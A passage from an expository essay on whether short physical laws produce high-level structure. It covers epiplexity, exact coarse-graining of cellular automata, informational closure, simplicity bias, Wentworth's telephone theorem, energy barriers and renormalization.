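where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is the average number of bits it takes to record the data using the program's probabilities. Epiplexity is the length of the best program. The second term, for that program, is the time-bounded entropy. The two terms correspond to the set and the position in a two-part description, but the program has to be fast.

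For coin tosses, the best program gives every string the same probability, so epiplexity is close to zero and nearly all the information is entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same holds for the output of secure pseudorandom generators. If a generator stretches a random 500-bit seed into a million bits, the ordinary entropy of the output is 500 bits. But for an observer limited to practical running times, the entropy is nearly a million bits, and the epiplexity is still close to zero.

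Researchers estimated epiplexity by training neural networks, because searching through all programs is impossible. One estimate adds up how far the network's error on each new batch of data exceeds its final error. The total is small for random data, where the error never falls, and for very simple data, where it falls almost at once. It is large when the network keeps improving for a long time. A slower and more rigorous method generally gave lower estimates but usually ranked the data sets in much the same order.

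They tested the measure on three cellular automata, which differ only in their 8-bit rule tables. The network received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, had little entropy and little epiplexity. Rule 30 had maximum entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54, which produces small moving patterns that collide, had moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

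In natural data, epiplexity was highest for web text, lower for chess games and lowest for small photographs. More than 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was random.

An observer may also need more structure than the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues generated random sequences from an alphabet of eight symbols, in which each symbol set the probabilities for the next, and gave a network only some of those probabilities. The network learned to use the probabilities it was given and to infer the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the sequence did no inference. Epiplexity was higher than when the network was given all the probabilities or none of them.

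### Why a bounded observer needs high-level descriptions

Suppose someone who knows the position and momentum of every atom in the Earth wants to predict where the planet will be in a year. Adding the laws of planetary motion would make the description longer without adding information, because the atomic laws already imply them. But the Earth has about 10^50 atoms, and a simulation with time steps of 10^-15 seconds needs about 3 × 10^22 steps to cover a year. A computer that updates 10^18 atoms per second would take about 3 × 10^54 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. Treating the planet as a single point with a position and a velocity gives a good answer in a fraction of a second. Anyone with limited time therefore benefits from including the planetary laws, even though they lengthen the description.

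Finzi and colleagues observed a similar trade-off in rule 54. They trained one kind of network to predict the final row directly and another to work through the intermediate rows. With little computation, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as its computation increased. They think it was learning to recognise more of the moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because that network had learned the short low-level rule.

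They use this difference to define emergence. A system is emergent if two observers with different time limits need equally long programs to predict one step, but the slower observer needs a longer program than the faster one to predict many steps, and this gap widens as the system grows. They expect Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton with many patterns that move and collide, to meet this definition but haven't proved that it does.

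### Do these measures rescue the compression argument?

The reader who raised the main objection to the compression argument suggested replacing K with the minimal sufficient statistic or a memory-bounded version of K. Ruthenis accepted the minimal sufficient statistic but asked whether using it would change anything. The reader answered that the change would matter a lot if the laws were simple and the initial state was noise. The statistic would then contain only the laws, as in the toy gas, and high-level structure would compress nothing.

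This is mostly right, but the minimal sufficient statistic can include a few high-level facts, such as energy or initial temperature. Specifying the temperature of a box of air can save around 10^24 bits, which would produce an enormous drop in the structure function. Specifying a low-entropy start would do the same. Bédard and Bergeron also consider a chaotic system recorded only at long intervals. If the system spends equal time in all the states allowed by its conserved quantities, such as energy, then the set of those states is sufficient for the record. Species and economies would still be missing from the statistic, because they come from the laws and the noise.

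Weighting worlds by sophistication instead of K wouldn't help explain stable structure either. Noise would no longer lower a world's weight, but two worlds with the same laws and equally noisy initial conditions would get about the same weight, even if only one developed lasting structure.

Limiting how long programs can run looks more promising. Suppose the 500-bit program for the history of the 1,000 variables takes too long for the observer to run. The best remaining description may be the one that uses the common bits and their high-level law, and it is less than half as long as the full record. If so, the compression argument works, because the time limit rules out the shorter program that was the counterexample.

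However, a time limit makes much less difference to a complete low-level history. The triangle that rule 30 produces in 1,000 steps has about a million cells, and a program that applies the rule can produce it in about a million updates. Computing the history therefore takes only a little longer than printing it. Checking it is just as fast, since each row only has to follow from the one above. A bounded observer who sees every cell at every step therefore still needs only the laws and the first row to describe the history. Quantum systems may be an exception, because with known methods, the work of simulating them on an ordinary computer generally grows exponentially with the number of particles.

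High-level descriptions become useful when an observer sees only part of the world or wants to predict far ahead without computing every step. This helps explain why creatures inside a world would think in terms of planets rather than atoms, but not why we should expect a world to contain anything like planets. To explain that, the prior itself would have to depend on running time, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which favours programs that are both short and fast. But a program that runs simple laws one step at a time is already short and fairly fast for the amount of history it produces, so even this prior gives no clear advantage to histories with high-level structure.

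A limit on computation also can't create shortcuts that the laws don't allow. Rule 30 takes as few bits to state as rule 54, so a simplicity prior gives them about the same weight. But the networks learned nothing useful from rule 30, and the difference has to come from how the two rules work.

### Dependence on the observer

Measures with a time limit are less objective than K, because there is no natural choice of limit, and changing it can change which regularities count as structure.

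The results depend on the order of the data and the learner's prior knowledge, as well as on speed. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats and found higher epiplexity when the final position came before the moves than when it came after. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse if the learner already has the simulator's code. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines a related measure, the information that a learner's internal state contains about its environment, and describes it as inherently observer-dependent.

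The dependence may be milder in practice than the rule 54 experiment suggests. Finzi and colleagues expect that with natural data, more computation will usually reveal more structure. They think a very short program, such as a simulation of basic physics, might reproduce such data, but that no physically realistic observer could run it. If so, humans and AI systems are all in the position of the direct network and need some high-level description. They could still need different descriptions, because an observer with more computation may be able to use a more detailed summary, or calculate directly what another observer has to summarise.

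## Tests in cellular automata and simple maps

Rule 30 is one of the 256 elementary cellular automata, each defined by a different 8-bit table. All of them are about equally simple, so researchers can check every one to see how often a short law permits a simple high-level description.

### Summarising and evolving in either order

Suppose we want to know the high-level state of a row of cells some steps from now. We can run the low-level rule and then summarise the result, or we can summarise the row now and run a high-level rule on the summary. A coarse-graining of a deterministic rule is exact if both methods always give the same answer:

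P(A^T(row)) = B(P(row)) for every row,

where P is the summary, A is the low-level rule, B is the high-level rule, and T is the number of low-level steps in one high-level step.

Rule 128 meets this condition. If black cells are 1 and white cells are 0, each step replaces a cell with the AND of itself and its two neighbours, so it is 1 only if all three were 1. After two steps, a cell is the AND of five original cells. Suppose we group the cells in pairs and summarise each pair by its AND. After two steps, a pair's summary is the AND of six original cells, the pair itself and two cells on each side. These six cells form three neighbouring pairs, so the new summary is the AND of three old summaries. Two steps of rule 128 on the cells are therefore one step of rule 128 on the pairs.

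For example, the row 00 11 11 11 01 has the summaries 0 1 1 1 0. Two steps turn the row into 00 00 11 00 00, which has the summaries 0 0 1 0 0. One step of rule 128 on the original summaries also gives 0 0 1 0 0.

If we summarise each pair by OR instead, the method fails. The rows 01 11 10 and 11 11 11 both have the summaries 1 1 1, but two steps later the middle pair is 00 in one case and 11 in the other, so no rule that uses only the summaries can predict both.

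### The search through the 256 rules

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for exact coarse-grainings of all 256 rules. For blocks of two, three and four cells, they tried every summary with two values (65,534 of them for blocks of four, excluding the two that give every block the same value). They also tried merging just two of the possible blocks and then making any further mergers that exactness required, which often led to summaries with many values.

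They found an exact coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them that swap left with right, black with white, or both.

Some of the summaries they found resemble ordinary high-level descriptions. Rule 184 is a simple model of a one-lane road, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. If we group the cells in pairs and record only how many cars each pair contains, we get three states that follow an exact rule of their own. These states roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and a traffic jam.

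Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. But if we group its cells in threes, and call a group black only when all three cells are black, the groups follow rule 128 exactly. If coin tosses set the first row, one group in eight is black at the start, but only one in 32,768 is still black after two high-level steps. The high-level row is then almost entirely white, so it is easy to predict but gives very little information about the random-looking pattern underneath.

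Exact summaries also exist for universal automata, which can carry out any computation given a suitable first row. No algorithm can answer every question about the long-run behaviour of a universal automaton. Rule 110 is universal, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found that with blocks of 12 cells, they could remove 1,131 of its 4,096 possible blocks by merging, and lose only distinctions that make no difference later. They also studied a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik, who left some entries of the rule table open. If those entries leave a cell unchanged, the automaton has a four-valued summary that never changes, which records three kinds of persistent structure and ignores everything else. So a world can be unpredictable in detail and still have some perfectly predictable high-level facts.

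A summary can be exact and predictable but still leave out part of a system's behavior. In a shorter paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld imagine cells that each hold a letter and a digit, where the letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. Ignoring the letters gives an exact and predictable summary, but it contains no information about what the letters do.

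### Empty summaries

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it looks because some exact summaries carry no useful information. Under rule 110, the block 01010 can appear in the first row but never afterwards. We can therefore give 01010 the value 1 and every other block of five cells the value 0. After the first high-level step, the summary is always 0 everywhere. This meets the exactness condition, with rule 0 (which turns every cell white) as the high-level rule.

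A Garden of Eden is a row that no earlier row leads to. *A Survey of Cellular Automata* (2016) recounts the theorems of Moore and Myhill, which show that a rule has such rows exactly when it loses information, meaning that two rows differing in only a few places can lead to the same next row. Any rule with a Garden of Eden also has some finite block that can never arise, so it has an empty coarse-graining of this kind.

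A list in *A Note on Elementary Cellular Automata Classification* (2013) implies that only 30 of the 256 rules have no unreachable rows, counting versions with left and right or black and white swapped. This divides the rules as follows.

| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Exact coarse-graining |
|---|---|---|
| Some block can never arise | 226 | Always exists, but may be empty |
| Every block can arise, and the new colour depends only on whether the number of black cells among certain neighbours is odd or even | 14 | Found for all of them |
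| Every block can arise, and the rule has no such odd-or-even form | 16 | None found |

The first two groups add up to 240. Israeli and Goldenfeld's count would have been the same even if none of the 226 rules had an informative summary. Some do, such as rule 184, but we can't tell from the count how many do.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search for two-valued summaries to blocks of seven cells. The original method would have needed about 10^27 years. Their method abandons a candidate summary as soon as part of it fails, and it ran on a laptop. They found 56 new coarse-grainings. By their list, 32 of these lead to rule 0 or to rule 255, which turns every cell black. Another 12 lead to rule 204, which leaves every cell as it is, so these summaries describe high-level facts that never change.

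The empty summaries also depend on information loss, which does not occur in known fundamental physics. Reversible laws lose no information, so every state has a predecessor and no block is missing. Only six of the 256 rules are reversible, and they only copy the row, shift it sideways or swap its colours. We can therefore learn little from the elementary automata about reversible worlds in which things interact.

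### Do short rules make summaries more likely?

Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that coarse-grainings are common because the rules are short. The table for a single-cell rule takes 8 bits. The table for blocks of two cells has 64 entries of 2 bits each, or 128 bits, and the table for blocks of seven has about 15 million bits. A short program can generate either of these larger tables from the original 8 bits. They conjectured that such a compressible table has so many regularities that some exact coarse-graining is likely to exist.

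Their comparison with random tables supports this. With blocks of two, about a third of the 256 rules had an exact two-valued summary, compared with only about one in 16 million random tables of the same size. Most of those random successes were probably trivial cases in which one of the four possible blocks never appeared among the 64 entries, which happens in about one table in 25 million.

They also generated random tables whose compressibility they could control, by choosing the first few bits of a table at random and calculating every later bit from the few bits before it. As the tables became more compressible, the share with an exact summary rose towards 100 per cent. The same happened when they required each of the summary's two values to cover half of the possible states, which was meant to exclude empty summaries.

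That precaution doesn't fully work. Suppose there are 32 states, each written as 5 bits, and each bit of the table depends on the four before it. The first four bits of an entry then determine the fifth, so at most 16 of the 32 states can appear in the table. If those states get the value 0 and the missing ones get 1, the states are divided equally, but the summary is still empty. Success was therefore guaranteed for the most compressible tables.

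In *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata*, Magiera and Dzwinel (2014) found that the proportion of elementary automata with a coarse-graining rises strongly as the blocks get larger. This fits the conjecture, but larger blocks also give more chances for a coarse-graining to be missing.

Rule 30 is evidence against the conjecture, at least for the block sizes searched so far. Its tables are as compressible as those of rule 128, yet Song and Grochow's exhaustive search found no two-valued summary for it. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that summaries exist for the 16 resistant rules and that they lacked only the computing power to find them. Song and Grochow left open whether any exist.

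### Closure

The condition for an exact coarse-graining is too strict for worlds in which the high-level state changes partly by chance. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use a condition that also covers these. A high-level history is informationally closed if knowing the low-level past would not improve predictions of the high-level future:

I(high-level past; high-level future) = I(low-level past; high-level future).

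Every exact coarse-graining meets this condition, because the present summary already determines all the later ones.

One example is the Ehrenfest model, in which 40 molecules occupy two connected chambers. In the simplest version, one molecule chosen at random moves to the other chamber at each step. If 30 molecules are in the left chamber, their number falls to 29 with probability 3/4 and rises to 31 with probability 1/4, regardless of which 30 they are. Recording which chamber each molecule is in takes 40 bits, but recording only the number on the left takes fewer than 6 and predicts future values of that number just as well.

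Rosas and colleagues also define computational closure, which compares how the two levels process information. At each level, they group all the pasts that lead to the same predictions about that level's future, and call each group a causal state. A high-level description is computationally closed if each of its causal states is a merger of whole low-level causal states. In the Ehrenfest model, the low-level causal states are the 2^40 possible arrangements of the molecules, and the high-level ones are the 41 possible counts. Each count merges all the arrangements that produce it, so the condition holds. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure implies computational closure for any summary of the present low-level state, but that the converse is false.

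Closure doesn't guarantee that a summary is informative. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells it depends on are 1. If the row is joined into a ring, each old cell affects exactly three new ones, so an odd number of 1s stays odd and an even number stays even. The even-or-odd bit, which was useless for the box of air, never changes under rule 150. But it is only one bit, and working it out requires knowing every cell. It also doesn't help predict the value of any particular cell.

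Under rule 60, each old cell affects exactly two new ones, so the number of 1s is always even after the first step. The summary is still closed but no longer carries any information. Pure noise is also closed, because knowing its past doesn't help predict it. Rosas and colleagues class both cases as trivial because each has only one causal state.

### Automatic searches for high-level descriptions

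A system with five states has 52 possible coarse-grainings, and one with ten has 115,975. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) examines all 52 for one five-state system and finds that only five add to a measure of how reliably causes and effects determine each other. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which introduces this measure, reports that many coarse-grainings leave it unchanged or lower it. These examples show that a system can have several useful levels, but they don't show how often short laws produce them, because the systems were chosen to illustrate different patterns.

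Jain and Nichele (2025), in *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA*, automatically filtered patterns from all 88 elementary rules that remain distinct when mirror images and colour swaps count as the same. Their program counts how often each pair of neighbouring cells occurs in a pattern, then colours the common pairs white and the rare ones black. This removes the regular background and reveals unusual features, such as the diagonal tracks of moving patterns in rule 54. The method does not require the filtered picture to follow a rule of its own, so it can reveal structure without giving a way to predict it.

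Exact coarse-graining with fixed blocks has the opposite weakness, because it can miss objects that move. A glider in Conway's Game of Life is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. Ruthenis points out in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* that no fixed set of cells makes up the glider, although it is an obvious high-level object. Rule 54 may be a similar case. Neural networks learned a great deal from its colliding patterns, but Song and Grochow's larger blocks added only the empty coarse-grainings to rules 0 and 255.

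Physical summaries are usually approximate as well. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) puts several existing theories into a common form that allows both strict and approximate closure. So even where no exact summary has been found, as with rule 30, a useful approximate one may exist.

### Simplicity bias

Other studies examine which outputs a simple process is likely to produce. According to Levin's coding theorem, a universal computer running a program chosen by coin tosses prints x with a probability of about 2^(−K(x)). *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that natural settings have neither universal computers nor purely random programs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

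In 2018, Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis proposed a version for ordinary processes that turn an input into an output. If the input is random, the probability of output x has an upper bound:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aC(x) − b),

where C(x) is an estimate of K(x), often from a file compressor, and a and b are constants for the process. The reasoning is that anyone with a short program for the process can calculate the probability of every output and give shorter codes to the likelier ones. An output with probability P then takes about log(1/P) bits to describe, so an output that needs a long description can't be likely.

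The bound doesn't hold for every process. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) lists three suggested conditions: the process should have many possible outputs, far more inputs than outputs, and a short description. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) adds that the process should be nonlinear and should not act as a pseudorandom generator, whose output would look complex when measured with a file compressor.

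The bound has worked well where these conditions hold. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that it works for RNA folding, systems of differential equations, a model of financial trading, and the functions that neural networks compute. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) adds a model of tooth development and two-dimensional shapes that assemble themselves from tiles to this list. In a 2019 talk, *Why the world is simple*, Louis suggested that many natural processes may strongly favour simple outputs.

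Simplicity bias requires complex outputs to be rare, but it does not require simple outputs to be common. According to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022), having many simple outputs with low probability is a typical sign of simplicity bias. These outputs tend to come from unusually simple inputs, which a random choice seldom picks.

A short law isn't enough to produce simplicity bias. The 2024 study of one-dimensional systems found the bias in the logistic map, x → μx(1 − x), when both the start and the setting μ varied, but not in the doubling map or the tent map. The doubling map's law is as short as the logistic map's, but with a uniformly random start, all its sequences of lefts and rights of the same length are equally likely, even the one with only lefts.

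Reversible laws also fail the condition that inputs outnumber outputs, because each final low-level state comes from exactly one initial state. If all initial states are equally likely, so are all final states. A bias can appear only when someone summarises the final state, and it depends on the summary they choose.

Even where there is a bias towards simple outputs, those outputs need not have stable levels. If μ in the logistic map is drawn uniformly from 0 to 4, it is below 3 three quarters of the time, and x then settles to a single value. The resulting sequence is simple, but there is hardly anything in it to summarise. The triangle that rule 30 grows from one black cell also has a short description, although much of it looks like noise. Many of the other outputs are single objects rather than histories. For example, we can't tell from the simple shape of a folded RNA molecule whether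 any summary of its atoms will predict what they do next.

### What short laws do and do not guarantee

A world with a short law can still have high-level structure. We can build a world that follows any short high-level rule by running that rule alongside another one, as with the letters and digits. Stating a second elementary rule takes only 8 more bits, plus a short instruction for combining the two. So under a simplicity prior, worlds with an exact high-level law have a substantial share of the weight. But the second rule could just as easily be rule 30, for which no exact summary is known.

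We therefore learn little about whether a law has an informative summary by knowing that it is short. The 256 rules differ in how they work, such as whether they lose information or preserve some total. In the Ehrenfest model, the number of molecules on the left is a sufficient summary because all the molecules behave alike. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) traces closed levels in general to symmetries of this kind. Symmetry can also make a law shorter to state, since one rule then covers every molecule. But rule 30 also treats every cell alike, so only some kinds of symmetry let a summary ignore the details.

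## Explanations from locality, conservation and scale

Rule 184 and rule 30 take the same number of bits to state, but only rule 184 has a known exact summary. One difference is that cars in rule 184 never appear or vanish, while the number of black cells in rule 30 keeps changing. Physicists usually explain high-level structure by features like this one, which a law can lack no matter how short it is. The main candidates are locality (things directly affect only their neighbours), conservation (some totals never change) and scale (large things hardly depend on the details of small ones).

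### Locality and the telephone theorem

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is a single bit and each player passes on the wrong value one time in a hundred. The first listener's version carries 0.92 bits of information about the original, the hundredth listener's carries 0.013 bits, and the five-hundredth listener's carries about a billionth of a bit. Small errors at each step eventually destroy the message, so only information that every player passes on almost perfectly can reach the end of a long line.

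Wentworth (2021), in *Information at a Distance Is Mediated by Deterministic Constraints*, models the whole world as a game of Telephone. Because physics is local, the heat of a toaster can affect a distant thermometer only by way of the layers of air in between. Call the state of the toaster M0 and the states of successive layers M1, M2 and so on. Each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it, so the mutual information I(M0; Mn) can never rise as n grows. It can't fall below zero either, so it must level off. In the limit, neighbouring layers have the same information about the toaster:

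P(M0 | Mn) = P(M0 | Mn+1).

According to the telephone theorem, the surviving information is carried by some quantity f whose value stays the same from layer to layer. We can compute f from either of two adjacent layers and get the same result, so f(Mn) = f(Mn+1), although the formula for f may differ between layers. All other information is eventually lost.

The layers can also be moments in time. In Wentworth's example of a sealed box of gas, each layer is the state of all the molecules at one moment. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay constant from layer to layer, and together they determine the temperature, density and pressure.

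The quantity doesn't have to keep its value exactly at any step. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and repeats this with each new piece. If each cut is off by about 1 mm, a single string after 20 generations is off by about 4.5 mm, but the average length of the million strings in that generation is off by only about 1 mm. The averages of successive generations never agree perfectly, but they get closer, so information about the original length survives.

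The theorem does not determine how much information survives. As Jenner, Lang and Chan point out in the appendix to *Natural Abstractions*, it also holds for a chain in which every layer preserves everything, where f is the whole low-level state. They say Wentworth is wrong when he cites the theorem, as he sometimes has, as showing that distant parts of a system interact through a low-dimensional summary. For example, a world whose only law shifts every cell one place to the right would satisfy the theorem without having any summary smaller than its full state.

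Wentworth's slides for a Topos Institute talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, instead present low dimension as an empirical finding. One example lists how strongly distant variables vary together along successive independent combinations. The first five values are about 598,000, 121, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002, so one combination accounts for nearly all of the connection. We would hope to see this, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

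Wentworth's best guess is still that locality in spacetime is the main factor, and that universes with very different physics would have many of the same high-level concepts if causes in them were arranged in a similar four-dimensional spacetime. Locality forces information to pass through intermediate steps, where noise can erase it. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, a mouse fleeing from a cat needs to track the cat's position but not its individual hairs, because noise erases the hairs' effects before they reach the mouse. Locality alone can't explain why information about the position survives when information about the hairs' movements doesn't. Rule 30 and Conway's Game of Life are also perfectly local, and Wentworth reported that attempts to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life "basically did not work".

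### Conservation and mixing

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar idea in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*. Suppose we number the molecules in a box of gas and try to predict the velocity of molecule 57 after a long time. Someone with a precise enough record of the starting state and enough computing power could simulate every collision and get the right answer. Anyone with much less of either can do no better than the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the standard spread of velocities for a given average energy. No summary between these two would let a slightly more intelligent observer predict better. Soares concludes that even a superintelligence would have to use energy, or something equivalent, to make this prediction.

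On this account, chaos matters because it makes an observer with limited precision lose track of the gas's old details as fast as new ones become visible. This rate is the gas's Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy. But mixing cannot change the gas's total energy.

Quantum circuits let researchers add a conserved quantity without changing locality. These circuits are chains of qubits (quantum systems with two basic states) in which random operations act on neighbours. *Operator hydrodynamics, OTOCs, and entanglement growth in systems without conservation laws* (2017) considers chains that conserve nothing, where a local disturbance spreads at a steady speed and gets scrambled as it goes. In *Operator spreading and the emergence of dissipative hydrodynamics under unitary evolution*, Khemani, Vishwanath and Huse (2017) require the operations to conserve the total charge. Part of the disturbance, the local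 density of charge, then spreads slowly by diffusion. It steadily emits the rest, which spreads quickly and gets scrambled.

If all the charge starts in one half of a chain of n sites, the chain needs at least on the order of n² steps to reach equilibrium, according to *Fluctuations of subsystem entropies at late times* (2020). For 1,000 sites that is around a million steps, while a front moving at a steady speed crosses the chain in around a thousand. The broadest variations in charge fade last, so a coarse map of the charge is still useful long after the other details have become unpredictable. *Diffusive hydrodynamics of out-of-time-ordered correlators with charge conservation* (2017) finds the same slow relaxation and argues that it also explains earlier simulations of systems that conserve energy and have no randomness in their laws.

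Mixing isn't guaranteed, however. In *Slow thermalization and subdiffusion in U(1) conserving Floquet random circuits*, Jonay and colleagues (2022) studied the simplest version of such a circuit that repeats the same operations in every period. At the sizes they could simulate, it didn't reliably reach equilibrium. The charge alone isn't a sufficient summary of such a system, because other details also survive. Small changes restored the mixing, such as letting each operation act on three sites instead of two.

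Soares's first doubt is that no law of physics conserves ordinary objects such as windows, or properties such as their width or tint. Wentworth requires only that we can infer a quantity from its surroundings, as a thermometer lets us infer the energy of a whole gas from a few molecules. We can often infer a window's width, for instance, from the other windows in the building. But Soares found that Wentworth's theorem about such quantities required infinitely many variables, and objected that there are only finitely many windows. A commenter answered that the theorem covers only functions with finite entropy, which deals with the infinity. That answer still leaves open how accurate the result is for a building with 40 windows.

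Soares also found a gap that would remain with infinitely many windows. Even if only a little information survives over long distances, extracting it from what we observe might take a long and complicated calculation. Wentworth had assumed in the mathematics that a short summary of the observations exists, and agreed that this was a serious gap.

### Energy barriers and separated timescales

Windows last because of energy barriers, not an exact conservation law. A simpler case is a magnetic grain on a hard disk, which stores a bit in the direction of its magnetisation. Heat gives the grain perhaps a billion chances per second to reverse. But a reversal takes an energy E, and the probability that heat supplies this energy on any one chance is about e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.

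The bit lasts about half a second if the barrier is 20 kT, about seven years if it is 40 kT, and nearly four billion years if it is 60 kT. The barrier is roughly proportional to the grain's volume, so doubling the volume can extend the bit's lifetime from half a second to seven years. The same kind of barrier keeps a solid object in shape. An atom in a piece of iron at room temperature faces a barrier of around 100 kT to change places. At 10^13 attempts per second, changing places would take about 10^12 times the age of the universe.

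The barrier separates two timescales. Heat erases almost all trace of how the grain came to point up or down within a few nanoseconds, but the direction itself lasts for years. Between those timescales, knowing the grain's past adds almost nothing to what we can predict from its present direction. The two directions therefore form a coarse-graining that is both stable and approximately Markovian, which is why Ebtekar and Hutter can give each setting of a computer memory its own cell.

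The telephone theorem misses this kind of stability because it concerns only the limit of infinitely many steps. For the grain with a barrier of 40 kT, a reading after a week still carries 0.97 bits about the original setting, but a reading after 30 years carries less than a ten-millionth of a bit, and in the limit the information is lost. Jenner, Lang and Chan suggest looking for plateaus, where the surviving information stays nearly constant for a long time before it falls again. The grain has a plateau at one bit that starts after a few nanoseconds and lasts for months. Planets, windows and species probably have similar plateaus, though nobody can calculate the barrier for species.

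### How scale removes parameters

Conservation and barriers explain why some facts last, while the renormalization group, a method from statistical physics, explains why large-scale behaviour depends on so few features of the laws. The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Physicists group the spins into blocks, replace each block with a single spin, and work out which interactions between the new spins would give the same statistics. They then repeat the process with larger and larger blocks.

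Each step changes the parameters of the model. Near the critical point, the temperature below which the magnet becomes ordered, a step that shrinks lengths by a factor b multiplies each suitable combination of parameters by b^y, where y depends on the combination. Physicists call a combination relevant if y is positive, because it grows at every step, and irrelevant if y is negative. If y is −2, doubling the block size ten times makes the combination about a million times smaller. The Ising model has only two relevant combinations, which measure the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the magnetic field. This is why the same model also describes fluctuations in a fluid at its critical point, even though the fluid is made of different particles.

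*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) uses the Fisher information matrix to measure how this loss of parameters happens. The matrix shows how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly, and each of its eigenvalues corresponds to one combination of parameters. If one eigenvalue is 10^10 times smaller than another, measuring its combination takes 10^10 times as much data.

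In their model of diffusion, particles hop along a line. Seven parameters give the probabilities of staying put or moving up to three sites in either direction. After one step, all seven eigenvalues are equal, so all the parameters matter equally. After many steps, the eigenvalues change with the number of steps t as follows.

| What the combination controls | Eigenvalue grows as | Change when t is ten times larger |
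|---|---|---|
| Rate at which particles appear or vanish | t^1.5 | 32 times larger |
| Drift to one side | t^0.5 | 3.2 times larger |
| Diffusion constant | t^−0.5 | 3.2 times smaller |
| Skew of the distribution | t^−1.5 | 32 times smaller |
| Kurtosis (weight of the tails) | t^−2.5 | 320 times smaller |
| Two further details of its shape | t^−3.5 and t^−4.5 | 3,200 and 32,000 times smaller |

If particles can't appear or vanish, the first row drops out. If left and right are equivalent, the second row does too. The diffusion constant then dominates, and it can't drop out because random motion always spreads particles. For example, one particle might be equally likely to make any of the seven moves, while another never moves exactly two sites but is equally likely to make any of the other five moves. Their distributions are easy to tell apart after one step. But the particles have the same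 diffusion constant, and after 100 steps both distributions are nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 sites.

Their second example was an Ising model at its critical point, on a grid of 64 by 64 spins. The model had 13 parameters, which were the magnetic field and 12 interactions between nearby spins. Machta and colleagues coarsened the model by observing only half the sites, then half of those, and so on. The two largest eigenvalues, which correspond to temperature and magnetic field, hardly shrank, while the others fell at every step.

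These results concern only the parameters of a law. High-level structure also needs the details of a system's state to fade, as they do in diffusion. For salt dissolved in still water, variations in concentration that repeat every millimetre fade in about 25 seconds, while those that repeat every metre take nearly ten months.

Machta and colleagues found similar hierarchies in models of radioactive decay, a neural network and signalling inside cells, which often have no clear gap between small and large scales. In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) suggest that the complex world is understandable for the same reason in all these cases. This explanation is promising for species and economies, which conservation laws do little to explain. But the hierarchy depends on what people measure, and it disappears if experiments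 measure each parameter separately. It may also partly reflect a habit of building models with more parameters than the data can distinguish.

### Why physical data need few parameters

A greyscale image with a million pixels and 256 shades can take 256^1,000,000 forms. A list of the probability that each one shows a cat would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe, yet neural networks with only millions of parameters can recognise cats. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that physics partly explains this success.

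Their argument starts from the Hamiltonian, the formula that gives the energy of each state of a system. For data, the corresponding quantity is the negative logarithm of the probability. Suppose a microphone records 1,000 air pressures in a row. An arbitrary formula for their joint probability could need infinitely many parameters. Hamiltonians in physics usually multiply at most two to four variables at a time, and if the limit is two, the formula has 501,501 parameters. If only pressures at neighbouring moments interact, about 2,000 remain. If the same rule also holds at every moment, only 3 remain. By their count, the Standard Model has 32 parameters.

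These savings apply to the probability distribution, not to any single recording. Lin and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with an instruction to generate a billion random bits, which is far shorter than the bits it produces. Their argument is therefore compatible with a history that takes an enormous number of bits to describe.

They also explain why summaries can form a hierarchy. About 10 cosmological parameters determine the statistics of ripples in the early universe, and recording those statistics takes about 10^4 numbers. These lead to a map of the microwave sky with about 10^8 numbers, and then to about 10^12 numbers recorded by the Planck satellite. Each stage depends only on the one before. Lin and colleagues prove that an analyst can work backwards through any such chain, one stage at a time, without losing any further information about the earlier stages. The summary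 at each stage can be short because the data came from a few causes.

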